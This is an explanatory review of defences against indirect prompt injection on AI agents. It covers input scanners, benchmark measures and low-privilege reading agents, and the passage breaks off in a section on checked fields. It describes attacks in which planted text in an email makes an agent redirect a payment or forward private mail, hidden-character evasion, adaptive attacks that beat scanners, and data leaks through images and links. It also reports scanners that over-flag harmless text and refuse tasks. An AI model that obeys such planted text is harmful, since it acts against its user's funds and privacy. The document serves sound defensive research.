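# Defence in depth against indirect prompt injection: input scanning and low-privilege reading agents

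## Why an AI agent can be commanded by the text it reads

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and an AI agent that reads the text carries them out, although its user never asked for this. Nobody has a complete cure, so developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that one may stop or limit an attack that another missed. Two of these layers deal with the incoming text. An input scanner checks it for planted instructions before the agent reads it. A reading agent, which is a separate model with few or no tools, reads it in the main agent's place and returns only a condensed or checked version. These layers are needed because of how a language model takes in text.

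### Agents, tool calls and the context

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as sending email or running code, to carry out a user's task. The model only writes text. Willison (2023) explains in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that the developer gives the model a fixed format for requesting an action, such as a line that names a mail search and its search terms. This line is a tool call. Ordinary software scans the model's output for it, runs the search, and pastes the results into the next prompt. The model reads the results and writes either another call or a final answer, which ends the loop.

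At each step, the model's input is its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results. The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers try to separate these sources by wrapping each stretch of text in a role tag, such as "system", "user" or "tool", and training the model to give each role a different level of authority. The model is supposed to use text tagged "tool" as information and never follow instructions in it.

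The role tags offer limited protection because they are themselves tokens, which an outsider can imitate, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) notes that trusted and untrusted tokens go through the same conversion and come out with no label to tell them apart. The model therefore has to learn any separation between them.

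Ye and colleagues measured how well models learn to use tags to identify who is speaking. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could pick up only the effect of the tags. Then they put text that sounded like a user inside tool tags. If the tags alone determined how a model represented the text, the probes should have registered it as tool text. In one model, they registered it as 87.6% user and 9.3% tool. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This result is a correlation, but it fits the idea that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds.

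Older software had a similar problem and mostly solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token. Marking out the data, or training the model to disregard orders found in it, lowers the odds of an attack succeeding. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but don't create a hard boundary.

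### Direct and indirect injection

The earliest prompt injections, in 2022, were direct, meaning that the attacker typed the prompt, usually to get around the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic account of indirect injection, in which the attacker never touches the system. Instead, the attacker puts text where a model is likely to retrieve it, such as a public web page, or emails it to someone whose assistant reads their mail. Greshake and colleagues tested this on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read the page open in the browser. Instructions on the page influenced the model even when a human visitor could not see them. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger.

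*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) does not distinguish between direct and indirect prompt injection, since both exploit the same weakness in the model. The difference matters a good deal to a defender, though. In an indirect attack, the user is the victim, and the software around the model fetches the outside text. The software can therefore keep track of which text came from outside, even if the model loses track, so a defender can place a scanner or a reading agent between that text and the main model.

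Models have improved since 2023, but a harmless test from November 2026 suggests the confusion persists. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asking for worked answers. One version of the file contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document and solved the extra problem anyway. One quiz can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that an assistant can notice something odd in a document and still act on it.

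### The confused deputy

The danger depends on what an agent has permission to do; solving an extra algebra problem harms nobody. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this problem its name in computer security, with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and let it overwrite the billing records.

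Hardy traced the fault to the compiler holding authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two apart. He rejected the idea of having the compiler check the file names it received, because people had legitimate reasons to name files in other directories and the list of sensitive files would never be complete. He preferred to have each party give the compiler a permission for a specific file, so that debugging output could go only where the user had the right to send it.

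Willison applied the term to email assistants, which act with their owner's authority on text that anyone can send them. David C argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do. He recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's, a rule he credits to an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have roughly the stranger's powers.

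### A supplier's email

Suppose a small firm uses an assistant that can search and send the firm's email and make payments from its account. The owner asks it to pay the invoice in the latest message from a regular supplier. The message looks ordinary, but someone has planted a request in it, perhaps in type too faint for a person to notice. The request is for the assistant to send the money to a different bank account and forward some of the firm's recent correspondence to an outside address. Whoever wrote the request has no authority to do either, but the assistant does.

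Forwarding correspondence has nothing to do with paying an invoice, so a check against the owner's instruction would expose that part of the request. The bank account is harder to catch, because the owner asked the assistant to take the payment details from the message, and a false account number looks just like a true one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts test tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. Some requests specify everything, some name the action but leave details such as the payee to a document, and some leave the choice of action open too, as when a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of the cases where the user had left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more closely specified kinds.

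The scenario is plausible. Criminals already take over or impersonate suppliers' email accounts to redirect payments, as Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* explains, citing Australian government advice. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes phishing messages written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. Later that month, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, published an account of an invoice fraud campaign with injections aimed at email agents.

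### Treating all outside text as hostile

The safe assumption is that any text the user or developer did not write may be hostile, including web pages, emails, files and the results of tool calls. Even an email from a long-standing supplier's address may come from an attacker who has taken over the mailbox. Ma and colleagues likewise trust the user, the model and the software that runs the tools, but distrust all content the tools return, because an agent cannot tell from the text alone who wrote it.

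In the supplier example, the message passes from the mail server through the mail tool into the assistant's context, where it can influence a payment. A scanner checks the message just before it enters the context. If the scanner flags the message, the software can withhold it, cut out the suspicious part or stop and ask the owner. If the scanner finds nothing, the assistant reads the whole original and can still use every tool, so an attack the scanner misses can do as much harm as it could with no scanner at all.

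A reading agent processes the message in its own context, with no tools for making payments or sending mail. The assistant, now the privileged agent, keeps the owner's request, the tools and the private data, and never sees the message. It receives only what the reading agent returns, such as an invoice number, an amount and an account number in fields that software has checked. The planted request may still hijack the reading agent completely, but the hijacked agent can do very little. It could still return a wrong account number that passes the software's check.

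The layers combine easily, since a scanner can inspect the message before the reading agent opens it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put more faith in isolation than in detection. Detection makes an attack harder, because the attacker must fool the detector as well as the agent, but it remains guesswork. They set a demanding standard for isolation: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful consequences. Hardy's compiler presented a similar choice between checking the names and dividing the authority.

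### Four measures on a hundred tasks

Researchers compare defences by counting outcomes. For example, a test might have 100 user tasks that each require the agent to read one email. If the agent completes 80 tasks when the emails are harmless, its benign utility is 80%. The tester then plants an injection in every email and runs the tasks again. If the agent does what the attacker wanted in 30 cases, the attack success rate is 30%. If it completes the user's task in 65 cases, its utility under attack is 65%.

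Suppose the agent now has a scanner that halts the task whenever it flags an email. The scanner flags 10 of the 100 harmless emails, a false positive rate of 10%, and 8 of those 10 tasks would have succeeded without it. It also flags 90 of the 100 injected emails. Of the 10 it misses, 3 lead to a hijack and 7 to a completed user task.

| Measure | No defence | Scanner that halts the task |
|---|---|---|
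| Benign utility | 80% | 72% |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 3% |
| Utility under attack | 65% | 7% |
| False positive rate | none to measure | 10% |

These invented figures show why no single column of a results table is enough to judge a defence. The scanner prevents nine hijacks in ten, but it also lets anyone who can send an email stop the assistant from working. An agent that refused every task would score 0% for attack success. If a task involves five emails and the scanner's errors are independent, a 10% false-positive rate per email interrupts about 41% of harmless tasks.

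Papers define utility under attack slightly differently. *SecOPD* (2026) warns that the measures are not mutually exclusive, since the attacker and the user can both get what they want in the same run. If the undefended agent also leaked the mail in 20 of the 65 runs where it paid the invoice, its utility under attack would still be 65% on a plain count. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts only runs without adversarial side effects, which would leave 45%.

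### AgentDojo, and fixed and adaptive attacks

AgentDojo is the test set that appears most often in this research. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; a Slack messaging account; a travel agency; and a bank. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same setting gave 629 security cases. In the bank setting, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker goal is to have as much money as possible sent to the attacker's account. This pairing is similar to the supplier example.

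The agent has to choose and make its own tool calls, and the injections appear where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes scoring by plain code, which checks the simulated accounts afterwards to see whether an email was sent or money moved. A language model would be a risky judge, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge too.

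The set has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* used. All of the growth is in the workspace setting, which went from 240 cases (38% of the total) to 560 (59%). An average over all cases therefore gives the workspace setting more weight in a recent paper than in an early one.

A larger difference is whether the attack is fixed or adaptive. AgentDojo comes with ready-made injections, and the usual choice is a message telling the agent that it must do another task before the user's. This attack is fixed because it was written in advance, without regard to the defence under test. An attacker repeatedly revises an adaptive attack against that defence. Debenedetti and colleagues did not intend their fixed attacks to be a final test, and designed the framework so that others could add adaptive ones.

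Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive tests support a claim of robustness. They follow a long-standing rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works, and they put no artificial limit on the attacker's computing power. The attacker tries a text, sees how it scores, keeps what helped and tries again. Ma and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who does not know which defence is running and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. Even so, on a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, a scanner built to detect injections, six rounds of revision raised the success rate from 0.0% for the fixed attack to 28.0% for the adaptive one.

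A low success rate for a fixed attack may also have little to do with the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added protection, Ma and colleagues found that AgentDojo's standard attack worked 0.3% of the time, so any scanner placed in front of that model would have appeared to stop nearly everything. The attack's wording has been public since 2024, and Ye and colleagues suspect that models often resist injections because they have memorised familiar ones. If so, a near-zero success rate is weak evidence that a model will resist a new injection.

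## How input scanners look for injected instructions

The simplest input scanners search for attacks whose wording is public. Others use a small trained classifier, ask a general-purpose language model whether the text contains injected instructions, or run a model on the text and observe its behaviour. Many scanners compute a score, and the developer sets the score at which text is flagged.

### Pattern rules and hidden characters

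A rule-based scanner flags any text that matches a phrase or pattern on its list. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) gives typical markers: a phrase telling the model to drop its earlier instructions, the name of a tool, or a request for credentials. Rules run almost instantly, and a developer can always see which one matched. But an attacker can word the same request in more ways than a list can cover.

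Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a simple rule set that they had fixed in advance. On their main test data it caught only 3.5% of injections, though it raised no false alarms. It also flagged 337 (22.9%) of 1,472 harmless prompts that discuss subjects such as security and system prompts. Shire and Kim meant these rules as a floor for comparison, and a better list would catch more injections. The false alarms are harder to fix, because people who write about attacks use the same words as attackers.

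Some rules deal with characters instead of phrases. A zero-width character takes up no space, so placing one inside a word can keep a pattern matcher from recognising the word without changing what a person sees. Replacing Latin letters with lookalikes from other alphabets has a similar effect. A scanner can strip the invisible characters and convert the lookalikes before it applies any other test. Stripping every zero-width character damages some legitimate text, since Persian spelling relies on one of them and many compound emoji rely on another.

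Words that are merely invisible on the page, like the extra problem in Howard's algebra quiz, need no such treatment, because a scanner can find them in the extracted text. A text scanner can't detect words inside an image until a tool extracts them, so it has to check that tool's output as well.

A statistical filter looks for text with high perplexity, meaning text that is improbable according to a language model. Some automated attacks produce strings of near-random tokens, which have high perplexity. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter tuned to give false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, built from 1,000 spam emails without injections. It detected 68.75% of such attacks on the Pro model and 75% on Flash. An injection in fluent English would not have the high perplexity this filter looks for.

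### Small trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts labelled as injections or as harmless. Developers often start from DeBERTa, a language model with under 200 million parameters that analyses text instead of writing it, and train it further on these examples. The classifier gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Three such scanners appear throughout the research: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard.

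The training data for the first two scanners is unpublished. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) published the training data for PIGuard, which was then also called InjecGuard. They combined 20 open datasets, giving 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Some formats were rare, so they had GPT-4o-mini write extra injections in 17 formats, including emails, web pages and log files. The extra examples helped the classifier catch more attacks, but also made it more likely to flag harmless sentences containing words common in attacks.

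Li and Liu found those words by feeding the classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts using the suspect words, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch.

Their test of this bias, NotInject, contains 339 harmless sentences with one to three trigger words each, such as a programmer's question about whether to "ignore" a warning. Li and Liu also measured how many real injections each scanner caught and how long it took:

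| Scanner | Harmless NotInject sentences flagged | Injections caught | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 43.4% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% | 7.9 s |

The comparison probably makes PIGuard look better than it is, because Li and Liu used the same prompt to generate the test sentences and the harmless texts they used to correct the model. Shire and Kim tried a similar correction on their own classifiers. The correction nearly eliminated false alarms on harmless prompts written to a set of guidelines, but left many on prompts from public collections of real conversations and instructions.

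Scanners often rely on single words. According to *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), inserting one trigger token into harmless text raised refusal rates by 40–50%, both in guard systems and in models trained to resist injection, while comparable neutral tokens had no such effect. *CAPTURE* (2025) addresses this by training separate detectors for particular subjects, such as films and Python programming, using harmless sentences from each subject that contain trigger words.

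Newer guard models are less prone to this. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard flagged none of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 3.54% of those with three. Granite's rate rose from 1.77% to 10.62%, while LLaDA-Guard flagged no sentences. NotInject contains no attacks, though, so a scanner that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

### General models as judges

A developer can also ask an ordinary language model whether a text contains an injection. In *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu et al., 2025), this model receives the tool result and the context of the user's task. If it detects a planted instruction, it copies out the passage. Ordinary software then finds and deletes that passage in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and the agent reads what is left.

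Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the guard. At least one of four standard attacks succeeded for 54.53% of the attack goals without the guard, and none succeeded with it. The guard wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. The same model could recognise injections that it would otherwise have followed, at least when it was only looking for them. However, these attacks were fixed, and adaptive ones can succeed much more often against scanners, as they did against PIGuard.

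Error rates depend heavily on the choice of guard model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.24% of the contaminated results with its original instructions. Adding a definition of prompt injection to those instructions cut this to 15.74% but raised the false positive rate from 0.06% to 11.24%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, flagged 62.57% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 75.71% of contaminated ones when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version had error rates close to zero either way.

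*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) found a similar spread among models small enough to run on a local computer. The attacks were emails from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked an email assistant. Google's Gemma caught 95.7% of the attacks but correctly cleared only 58.5% of NotInject's harmless sentences, while Microsoft's Phi caught 17.4% and cleared 99.1%. Wu and Maslowski then had one copy of the model argue that the text was harmless, another argue that it was an injection, and a third decide. With Gemma, this raised the share of harmless sentences cleared to 73.6% but lowered the share of attacks caught to 73.8%.

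Judging with a large model is also slow. In Li and Liu's measurements, GPT-4o took about 500 times as long as PIGuard, and an agent may read dozens of tool results in one task. *Palisade* (2024) combines a rule filter, a small classifier and a general model, and reports far fewer missed injections. But combining layers increases false positives if any one layer can flag a text on its own. Three layers that each flag 1% of harmless texts, independently of one another, together flag about 3%.

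### Watching what the text does to a model

The scanners above examine the text itself. A behavioural test instead gives the text to a model and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

The oldest version is known-answer detection. The scanner generates a random secret key, then tells a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text being tested. If the key is missing from the model's output, the scanner flags the text, because the model probably followed an instruction in it.

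This test works best with a model that is easily hijacked, since a model that resists the injection will repeat the key and the scanner will let the text through. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detection model to be more vulnerable to injection. Training alternates between two steps. The first is an automated search for wording that lets an injection hijack the application's model while the detection model still returns the key. The second adjusts the detection model so that it fails to return the key on those texts but still returns it on clean ones.

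Liu and colleagues report that DataSentinel had a false positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of attacked texts for any of the existing attacks they tried. Their tests used seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, with one task injected into another. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that DataSentinel still flagged only 0.10% of clean tool results but missed 48.78% of contaminated ones. One likely reason is that AgentDojo's injections ask for tool calls inside a longer job, which looks little like the tasks DataSentinel was trained on.

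*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects injections by checking the agent's behaviour. It is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. At each step, MELON runs the model a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it. It records the tool calls from this run. If a call in the real run closely resembles any recorded call, MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

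In the earlier supplier example, the agent in the real run might try to forward the firm's correspondence to an outside address. The second run leaves out the invoice job but includes the same email, so the agent would try to forward the correspondence there too. The match shows that the email prompted the attempt. MELON keeps the second run's calls from earlier steps for comparison, because a hijacked agent may finish part of the user's job before starting the attacker's.

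With GPT-4o, MELON lowered the average success rate of four fixed attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, although its two passes can run in parallel. It also misses attacks that need no tool call. Of the 66 attacks that got past MELON and that Zhu and colleagues examined, 73% were meant to make the agent say something, such as recommending an expensive purchase.

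Some detectors look inside the model instead of at its output. *PIShield* (2025) describes three. TaskTracker compares the model's internal state before and after it reads the outside text. AttentionTracker checks whether the model's attention has moved from the original instruction to an injected one. PIShield uses the model's internal representation of the last token at a chosen layer, where a linear boundary separates clean prompts from contaminated ones. All three need access to the model's internals, which API providers generally don't give their customers.

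### Why the scanner needs to know the user's task

An email might say to send the attached report to the accounts department. If the user asked the agent to deal with the email, the instruction is legitimate. If the user asked only for a summary, an agent that sends the report has let the sender control it. A scanner that checks only the email's text must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. More training data would not help, because the email does not contain the user's request.

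Ordinary documents, such as installation guides, recipes, forms and emails from colleagues, are full of instructions. A scanner that flags every instruction will constantly interrupt an office assistant, but one that looks only for hostile wording will miss a politely phrased attack.

Giving the scanner the user's task, as PromptArmor does, helps when the planted request is unrelated to that task, like the request to forward correspondence in the supplier example. It helps less when the attacker stays close to the task. *PIShield* notes that tests for a change of task can fail when the injection tells the model to give a wrong answer to the user's own question. Liu and colleagues found DataSentinel weaker in such cases too, since the attacker may need only false data, such as a wrong account number in an invoice, rather than an instruction.

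The user's task is also little help to a scanner when the user has let outside content decide what the agent should do. MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks (9.28%). In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks, not mistakes by the detector. They have a point, since injections work especially well on requests of this kind, but MELON still stopped jobs that the user wanted done.

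### Thresholds and the base rate

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent's users receive one million documents, of which 100 are hostile. If the scanner catches 95% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

- Of the 100 hostile documents, it flags 95.
- Of the 999,900 harmless documents, it flags 9,999.
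- The total is 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or 0.94%, are real.

For half the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag no more than about one harmless document in 10,500 while still catching 95 of the attacks. The share of real alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 10% of the documents were hostile, about 91% of the original scanner's alarms would be real.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this. In the example, a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) faces the same problem with LLMail-Inject, where only 0.814% of submissions in the contest's first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A detector of fully successful attacks could therefore be more than 99% accurate by always answering no.

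Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, at the cost of missing more attacks. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, recommend working backwards: choose a tolerable false positive rate, find the threshold that produces it, and see how many attacks the scanner still catches. Their own detector, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, caught 94.8% of injections at a false positive rate of 1%. Applied to the million documents above, its published rates would give these results:

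| False positive rate | Hostile documents caught (of 100) | Harmless documents flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

At the strictest setting, more than half the attacks get through and over 90% of the alarms are still false. The real figures could be worse, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds using their test data, which they say was a mistake.

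Weaker scanners have less room to adjust the threshold. On the same test data, Meta's first PromptGuard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs at its default threshold of 0.5. To bring false positives down to 1.03%, Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, where the scanner caught 12.8% of injections. Meta had reported 71% at a false positive rate of 1% on its own data. Shire and Kim lowered the threshold of Protect AI's scanner from 0.5 to 0.002. Detection rose from 85.8% to 91.3% of injections, while false alarms on their difficult harmless prompts rose from 21.6% to 32.2%. At its default setting, PromptGuard 2 flagged 15.2% of those prompts and caught 36.9% of the injections.

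Adjusting the threshold only helps with uncertain cases, and scanners raise many false alarms with high confidence. When Shire and Kim ran their own DeBERTa classifier on the same harmless prompts, it scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below but wrongly scored 32.1% at 0.9 or above. They also trained it five times from different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, so a developer who retrains a scanner has to set its threshold again.

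Published false positive rates also depend on what the researchers counted. For a DeBERTa detector on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues report a rate of 28.41% across individual tool results, while Zhu and colleagues report 61.86%, which corresponds to 60 of the 97 user tasks. If errors are independent, about three tool results per task would turn the lower rate into the higher per-task rate, which is the one users notice.

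### What the system can do after a flag

The strictest response is to block, by withholding the flagged text or halting the whole task. This keeps the injection away from the agent, but every false alarm leaves some or all of the user's task undone. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a standard detector to a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo cut benign utility from 83% to 41%. Halting also lowers utility under attack, as in the earlier hundred-task example. Zhu and colleagues point out that a perfect detector would reduce it to 0%, because it would halt every attacked task.

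Removing the suspicious passage lets the agent continue with the user's request, which is why PromptArmor raised utility under attack from 64.27% to 72.02% with GPT-4.1 as the guard, and to 76.35% with o4-mini. But the scanner has to find the whole injection, because anything it misses still reaches the agent. Its false alarms are also harder to notice. If it deletes a genuine item from a to-do list, the agent will report that the list is finished, and the user may never learn that something was missing.

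The system can instead pass the text on with a warning that it may contain an injection. A false alarm then does little harm, since the agent still has the full text. But the agent also receives the full text of any real injection, so the protection depends on the model taking the warning seriously. The assistants in Howard's test did not take their own suspicions seriously.

The system can ask the user, who is the only person who knows what the task was meant to include, but each question interrupts them. At the rates in the worked example, someone whose agent reads 100 documents a day would be asked about a harmless document about once a day and about a real injection roughly once every 105 days. After three months of false alarms, many people would approve the real injection without reading the question. The system must also show the flagged words in readable form, because they may be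 invisible in the original.

A developer can reduce the number of questions by asking only when a flagged document is about to influence a serious action. The system could summarise the supplier's email without interrupting anyone, but a payment based on it would wait for the owner to confirm the account number.

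## How a low-privilege agent reads untrusted text for a more powerful one

A reading agent can limit the damage when a scanner misses an injection. Willison set out the basic design in April 2023. Later versions differ mainly in what the reading agent may send back.

### Willison's two models and a controller

Willison's assistant has a privileged agent, a reading agent and a controller. He called the reading agent the quarantined model and warned developers that it might "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, starts the two models and passes material between them.

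The controller stores untrusted text under names such as $VAR1, and the privileged agent sees only the names. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

1. The privileged agent asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and reports only that name.
2. The privileged agent asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller replaces the name with the real email and sends the request to the reading agent.
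4. The reading agent writes a summary, which the controller stores as $VAR2.
5. The privileged agent tells the controller to show the user a short introduction followed by $VAR2, and the controller fills in the summary on the screen.

An injection in the email can take over the reading agent and make it write a false summary. But the summary goes to the user's screen and never to a model with tools.

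Willison allowed an exception when the reading agent only has to sort a text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the more powerful agent. That agent must refer to any output that could contain another injection by a name, without seeing the text itself. This applies even to text that has gone through several models, because a hijacked model can write an injection for the next one.

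He described his own solution as "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged agent undoes the protection. The user is a weak point too, since a hijacked reading agent could write a message that persuades them to paste private data into a website.

### What low privilege has to remove

An injection can do only as much damage as the model's tools allow. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. A reading agent should therefore have no tools that can make payments or send, delete or run anything.

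Some designs relax this rule. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a short-lived reading agent handles each tool result and may call further tools to finish its job. A separate model must approve any call that could change something outside the system, such as one that sends a message or buys something. That model receives the user's request and a list of the calls so far, but no tool results. The reading agents therefore keep some power, and the system's safety depends on a model's judgement.

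A reading agent without tools can still leak any private data it is given. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an email assistant whose reading agent drafts replies using the user's recent emails. A hijacked reading agent could hide private material in the draft, perhaps in invisible characters, and the privileged agent would send the draft without reading it. Giving the reading agent only the incoming message would prevent this leak, but the agent then couldn't write the reply, which has to draw on private emails.

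An injection that stays in an agent's memory has more chances to succeed, because the model processes it again at every later step. Wen and colleagues tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo. In tasks with four rounds of tool calls, injections that arrived in the first round succeeded 60.53% of the time, compared with 15.38% in the second, 5.88% in the third and none in the fourth. Later injections probably succeeded less often partly because they had fewer steps left in which to act. The reading agents in Wen and colleagues' system start without the main agent's memory or even the user's request, and the system discards their contexts when they finish.

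A reading agent with no tools can still cause data to be sent over the network. If an application displays an image from an outside address, it contacts that address, which can contain private data. A link can leak data in the same way when the user clicks on it. Willison's rule is that a model handling untrusted text alongside private data must not produce outbound links or images. Plain text is the safest way to display a reading agent's output.

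### The width of the return channel

Once a reading agent has lost these powers, an attacker has to work mainly through the answers the agent returns. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank answers by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no (at most one bit) to a choice from a list (a limited number of bits) to free text (no fixed limit). A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so eight options allow 3 bits and an eight-digit account number allows about 27. A hundred characters of ordinary keyboard text allow up to about 657 bits.

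The supplier's email, with its planted request to pay a different account and forward the firm's correspondence, shows how the channels differ. The assistant might receive any of these from the reading agent:

| Return channel | What comes back from the supplier's email |
|---|---|
| Free-text summary | A paragraph about the invoice |
| Rewritten document | The email with suspected instructions removed |
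| Checked fields | Supplier's name, invoice number, amount and account number |
| Typed values | The amount as a number, and a choice among the accounts on file |
| Reference | A name such as $VAR1, which the assistant cannot open |

### Summaries and rewritten documents

A free-text summary gives the weakest protection, because its text still enters the privileged agent's context. A hijacked reading agent can write the whole planted request into the summary. Even a reading agent that works properly may pass the request on, since it would be accurate to report that the supplier wants the firm to forward some correspondence. The privileged agent reads this with all its tools available, so it could still forward the correspondence and pay the wrong account.

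*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing systems of several agents, includes a defence of this kind. A reading agent summarises every tool result under fixed instructions to ignore any instructions in the content, copy only plain data such as filenames and numbers verbatim, and leave out long quotations and untrusted web addresses. If an injection overrides the fixed instructions, the attacker can put any text in the summary.

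*ORBIT* calls this defence a dual-LLM architecture, although Willison's original proposal forbids passing free text from the reading agent to the privileged one. A published result for a "dual LLM" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows what the reading agent could send back.

Summaries are popular because they work for most tasks. The main exceptions are tasks that depend on exact wording, such as checking a clause in a contract, and, under *ORBIT*'s instructions, tasks that need a link from the text.

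A sanitiser returns the document with suspected instructions removed. In *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026), which protects agents built into web browsers, trusted content goes directly to the privileged agent, and a reading agent cleans everything else first. The reading agent also inspects tools' descriptions of themselves, where a hostile tool could plant instructions. Wen and colleagues fall back on a sanitiser when the checking model refuses a call. It deletes commands, claims about roles, attempts to override rules and suggestions to use tools.

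A rewritten document can pass more text to the more powerful agent than a summary would. The advantage of rewriting is that a developer can restrict the sanitiser to deleting text, and software can then compare the result with the original and reject any added words. A hijacked sanitiser could still leave the injection in place, but it could not write a more persuasive one.

In the supplier's email, a working sanitiser would delete the request to forward correspondence but would probably leave the false account number. Like scanners, sanitisers also do badly when the user wants the instructions carried out, as with a to-do list or the payment terms on an invoice.

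### Checked fields

Extracting fields narrows the channel further. In *AgentSys*, the main agent lists the fields it wants and their types before it sees any result. For example, it might ask for a list of colleagues' names and email addresses. Because it commits to the list in advance, a hostile message can't make it accept extra fields.

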